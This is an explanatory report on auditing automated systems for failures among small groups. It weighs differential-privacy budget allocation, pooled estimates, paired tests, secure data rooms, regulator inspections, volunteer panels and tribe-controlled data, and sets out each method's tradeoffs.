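A publisher can also reduce the noise on the counts it distorts most. If 20 overlapping breakdowns share ε = 1 equally, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 28, which would hide the 12 errors. Giving half the privacy budget to the breakdown that includes the small group lowers its noise to 2.8. The noise on the other 19 rises to 54, but that is still small compared with a count of 1,000 errors.

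*SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Census Bureau protected privacy in its 2020 tables on detailed racial and ethnic groups, which include individual tribes. The Bureau allocated more than 99% of the privacy budget to detailed groups, such as the Navajo Nation, and less than 1% to broad regional ones, such as Europeans. As a result, the margin of error was only 3 or 11 people for a tribe, depending on the type of area, but 50 for a regional group.

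Optimizing how the privacy budget is divided can also help when the levels are geographic. *Optimal Allocation of Privacy Budget on Hierarchical Data Release* (2025) tested this on census data for Wyoming and gave most of the budget to the smallest areas. Splitting the same budget equally made the variance about four times as high.

These choices make the counts less accurate for other people. The noise in the detailed tables had to be large enough to hide someone who reported eight races. Haney and colleagues calculate that counting only three races per person would have reduced the margins of error by a third. The Bureau decided against this cap because it would have left some multiracial people out of their groups' counts.

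The Bureau also withheld very small counts, because otherwise noise would have made tribes appear in areas where they had no members. With the privacy budget used for tribal areas, the threshold was about 21. A tribe with 15 members in such an area would have about a one in six chance of appearing in the table, and if it did appear, its published count would average more than 23. An auditor who takes that count as the number of people a system should have reached would conclude that the system missed about a third of them, even if it reached all 15.

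When groups don't overlap, more accuracy for a small group means weaker protection for its members. In *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, Fitzsimons (2026) studies this tradeoff with a method that adds noise to the logarithm of each count, so the error grows with the group. Adding one person changes the logarithm of 1,000 by 0.001 but the logarithm of 10 by about 0.1, so the same noise hides a person far better in the larger group. If the average error is about 10% of the count and δ is one in 100,000, the formulas give an ε of about 0.04 for members of a group of 1,000 and about 3.9 for members of a group of 10. Fitzsimons also proves that no other method with the same relative accuracy can make protection improve faster as groups grow.

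Whoever divides the privacy budget has to know in advance which groups need a larger share. Giving more of it to one tribe's data, for example, doesn't help auditors find a failure among deaf users that nobody suspected.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Better privacy engineering doesn't help when the data includes too few people from a group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give an example from a hospital dataset in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Of the 5,000 patients in the test data, 620 were women aged 80 or older, and only six of those women were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients.

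One method fits a single statistical model to all the groups' results. An estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on results for other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women, as well as on medical facts such as earlier hospital visits. The model can give each group its own adjustment, but a penalty keeps that adjustment small unless the evidence for it is strong. In tests on random samples from 73,988 hospital admissions, the estimates were much more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still included the true value about as often as they should.

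However, those results are averages over all groups, and pooling works worst for a group unlike the rest. A simpler pooling method, which performed about as well in the same tests, shows why:

pooled rate = average + w · (observed rate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical difference between groups' true rates, and s is the standard error of the observed rate. For the group of 40, the observed rate is 30%, the average is 5% and s is √(0.05 × 0.95/40), or 3.4 percentage points. Herlihy and colleagues estimate the variance from all groups together, so the calculation of s uses the 5% average.

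| Typical difference between groups (τ) | Weight on the group's own result (w) | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 7% |
| 2 points | 25% | 11% |
| 5 points | 68% | 22% |

The auditor has to estimate τ from the same data. Suppose there are 19 other groups of 500 people, all with a true rate of 5%. The formula that Herlihy and colleagues use would typically put τ at about 1.6 points, because nearly all the data come from groups that hardly differ. The pooled rate for the small group would then be about 10%, a third of the observed rate. If the limit for every group were 12%, the system would pass.

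Privacy noise increases s, which strengthens the pull toward the average. With τ at 2 points, the pooled rate falls from 11% to 8.5% if the 12 errors are a noisy count at ε = 1, and to 5.1% at ε = 0.1, which would make the group look typical to someone who saw only that figure.

Pooling is still useful when an auditor has to compare many groups. Among 100 groups of ten people with a true error rate of 5%, about one will have three or more errors by chance, and pooling keeps the auditor from treating that observed rate of 30% or more as the group's true rate. But the auditor should report the raw counts beside the pooled rates and test them separately. A result that chance would produce once in 2.7 million groups needs an investigation, whatever the pooled estimate is.

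If a pooled model shows no difference between groups, that is weak evidence that none exists. In the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in how often the audited model missed patients who later returned to the hospital, but they concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question.

### Test cases that need no user data

An auditor who writes the test cases doesn't need users' records. Suppose the auditor sends hiring software 400 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests a different ethnic group in each version. The software selects both applicants in 60 pairs, only the majority applicant in 30 and only the minority applicant in 10. The selection rates are 22.5% for majority applicants and 17.5% for minority applicants. If these were 800 unrelated applications, the gap could easily be chance. But if the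 name made no difference, the 40 pairs with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about once in 450 tests.

A tester can audit an AI system with invented cases, which require no one's personal data and work for a group of any size. The cases can include a stated disability, or the same request written in two dialects. The public has to trust the tester to write realistic cases and trust the company not to treat test traffic differently.

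Auditors can test systems with real speech instead of invented text. Herlihy and colleagues reanalyzed a well-known study of speech recognition by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran recordings of Black and white speakers through systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. This method did not require the companies to know their own users' race. The two sets of recordings were equal in number and similar in other measured respects. Error rates were highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women.

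The reanalysis also shows that such tests can mislead when they treat related results as independent. The 4,282 recordings came from only 105 speakers, and recordings of one person tend to produce similar errors. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that some combinations of race and sex had errors that the separate effects of race and sex did not explain. When they averaged each speaker's results first, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects remained. A tester who rewords ten chatbot requests in 100 ways has the same problem, because the result still depends on ten requests.

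Paired tests also miss failures that come from differences in people's circumstances. Suppose hiring software rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and disabled applicants have such gaps more often. Two applications with the same work history, one of which mentions a disability, will get the same answer, so the test will miss the disparity. And because the tester chose the cases, the test doesn't show how often a failure occurs in real use.

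### Research data centers and secure rooms

An auditor who needs exact facts about real people has to work where the records are kept. For US government data, this is a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, where an auditor could count the older women in a small tribe.

The public has to trust the researchers, so the government screens them. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, applicants must have an approved project, undergo fingerprinting and a background investigation, and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. They can submit the background paperwork only after the project is approved, and should allow at least three to four months for this clearance, during which a company could release several new versions of its software.

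Fees depend on the agency. The Bureau of Economic Analysis charges an annual fee. The first year's fee is higher and is due before the background check. The National Center for Health Statistics charges for managing each project and for using its data, with additional fees for work at a federal center, according to its *Fees and Invoicing*. Each federal center may also charge for using its rooms.

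Most users have come from large research universities. America's DataHub (2023) described a project to find ways to reach other users and to address "known cost barriers". APDU objects that restricted access is the only alternative offered for data that the 2026 ban removes from public tables, and that rural communities may have no center nearby and no staff to send. The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026) notes that tribal governments can apply through the same federal portal as researchers.

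An agency can also stop accepting requests for its data. NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) reports that the National Center for Education Statistics has stopped taking new applications and paused its review of existing ones until further notice. Someone who wants to know whether school software fails a small group of students can't currently apply for that agency's records.

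These centers hold government data, so they can supply a group's size but not a private lender's decisions. A company could set up a similar room for its own records, where auditors work on site and take out only results that someone has checked. They could then read the files behind the 12 errors and find the cause, which they couldn't do with a noisy table. This fails if the company leaves out records or columns, or never recorded who belongs to the group. The EU's AI Act also has an exception that lets companies use sensitive data to test for bias, but they can't show data used under that exception to other parties.

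### Regulators who publish only a verdict

A regulator with the power to inspect records can examine all 40 cases in confidence, without the company's permission, and announce only that the system failed the group. This exposes much less than a table would, but it can still reveal one person's outcome. If a system fails when it makes errors for more than 10% of a group, five errors among 40 people are enough. Someone who knows the outcomes of 39 members, including four errors, would learn from the verdict that the system also made an error for the fortieth.

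The greater risk is that the public can't check the regulator's work. In New York City, for example, the department that enforces the hiring-software law missed most of the possible violations that the state comptroller's staff later found. A second body with the same access should therefore repeat some of the inspections. A regulator could also publish its test, its pass mark and a rough range for the group's size without exposing individuals.

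### Panels of paid volunteers

An auditor can recruit volunteers who agree to share their own data instead of asking companies for it. The volunteers report their race or disability, use the system and let the auditor record what happens. The proposed volunteer audits of social media platforms work this way.

Such a panel can include far more members of a small group than a random sample would. Detecting a 15% error rate against a 5% baseline takes 67 people. If the group makes up 0.5% of users, a random panel would need about 13,400 people to include 67 of them. At $50 each, the random panel would cost $670,000, while recruiting 67 members directly would cost $3,350 plus the cost of finding them. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* reports a similar advantage in simulated surveys, where allocating interviews without regard to group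 size made accuracy much more equal across groups than allocating them by population, although it cost more than the paper's optimized plan.

Participants have to trust the auditor with their data, and people whom a system has treated badly may be the least willing to join. Suppose members who experienced an error are half as likely to volunteer. The audit would then measure a true error rate of 15% as 8%, and an audit of 67 volunteers would flag the problem only about one time in six. Paying participants may help recruitment, but the auditor should also ask people who decline whether the system has failed them.

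Consent has a further limit in a very small group. If ten of a village's 12 deaf residents agree to publish their results, readers may draw conclusions about the other two, who never agreed.

### Data that the group controls

A group with its own institutions can make such decisions collectively. Many tribal nations already keep enrollment records and collect data for planning. Gregg and colleagues describe how the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma combines census data with its own figures to decide where to open a grocery store or daycare center. Liebler (2024), in *Federal Data and Tribal Data about Native People and Tribal Lands*, recommends using enrollment offices and partnerships with universities to improve tribal data.

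Noise in federal counts is part of the reason. Liebler compared published 2010 county counts with versions protected by the 2020 redistricting settings. In Iowa, the count of people who were only American Indian or Alaska Native fell to zero in at least one county and tripled in another. In Arizona, which has a much larger Native population, no county's count changed by more than about 2%.

The federal category has also changed. In 2020 the Census Bureau began reading up to 200 characters of each written answer about race instead of 30, and recording up to six groups from it instead of two. The share of American Indians and Alaska Natives whom the Bureau classified as non-Hispanic and of a single race then fell steeply. An auditor who compares a system's reach before and after 2020 could mistake this change for an improvement or a failure in the system. Tribal rolls are not affected by this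 change because they do not depend on how the Bureau codes written answers.

Suppose a tribe with 394 enrolled members wants to know whether a state's benefits software wrongly rejects them. The tribe and the state could match their records, perhaps with the kind of encryption LinkedIn uses between its two teams, so that neither sees the other's full list. The tribe could then count the wrong rejections exactly and decide whether to publish the number, share it with the state or keep it private.

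This arrangement requires the state to cooperate and members to trust their tribal government. That trust may be harder to justify if the tribe runs the program under audit. A small tribe may also have no statistician, and its roll covers only enrolled members. Many other groups, such as speakers of a rare dialect or people with an uncommon disability, have no government or membership list.

### Matching the remedy to the limit

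An auditor should first find out why a failure is hard to see, because a remedy for one cause may not help with another. For example, a research data center removes the privacy noise from a count of 40 people but can't make the group any larger.

| Remedy | Limit it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts with a known error | Bias from post-processing | Too noisy for a single small place |
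| Larger share of the privacy budget | Privacy noise | Someone must choose the groups in advance |
| Pooled estimates | Small samples | Can hide a failure unique to one group |
| Paired tests | Missing data and small samples | Miss failures that arise only in real use |
| Research data centers and secure rooms | Privacy noise and suppression | Delay, cost and records that nobody kept |
| Confidential inspection by a regulator | A company's refusal to share data | The public can't check the verdict |
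| Paid, consenting panels | Missing data and small samples | Volunteers may differ from other members |
| Data that the group controls | Missing data and merged categories | Few groups have records or staff |
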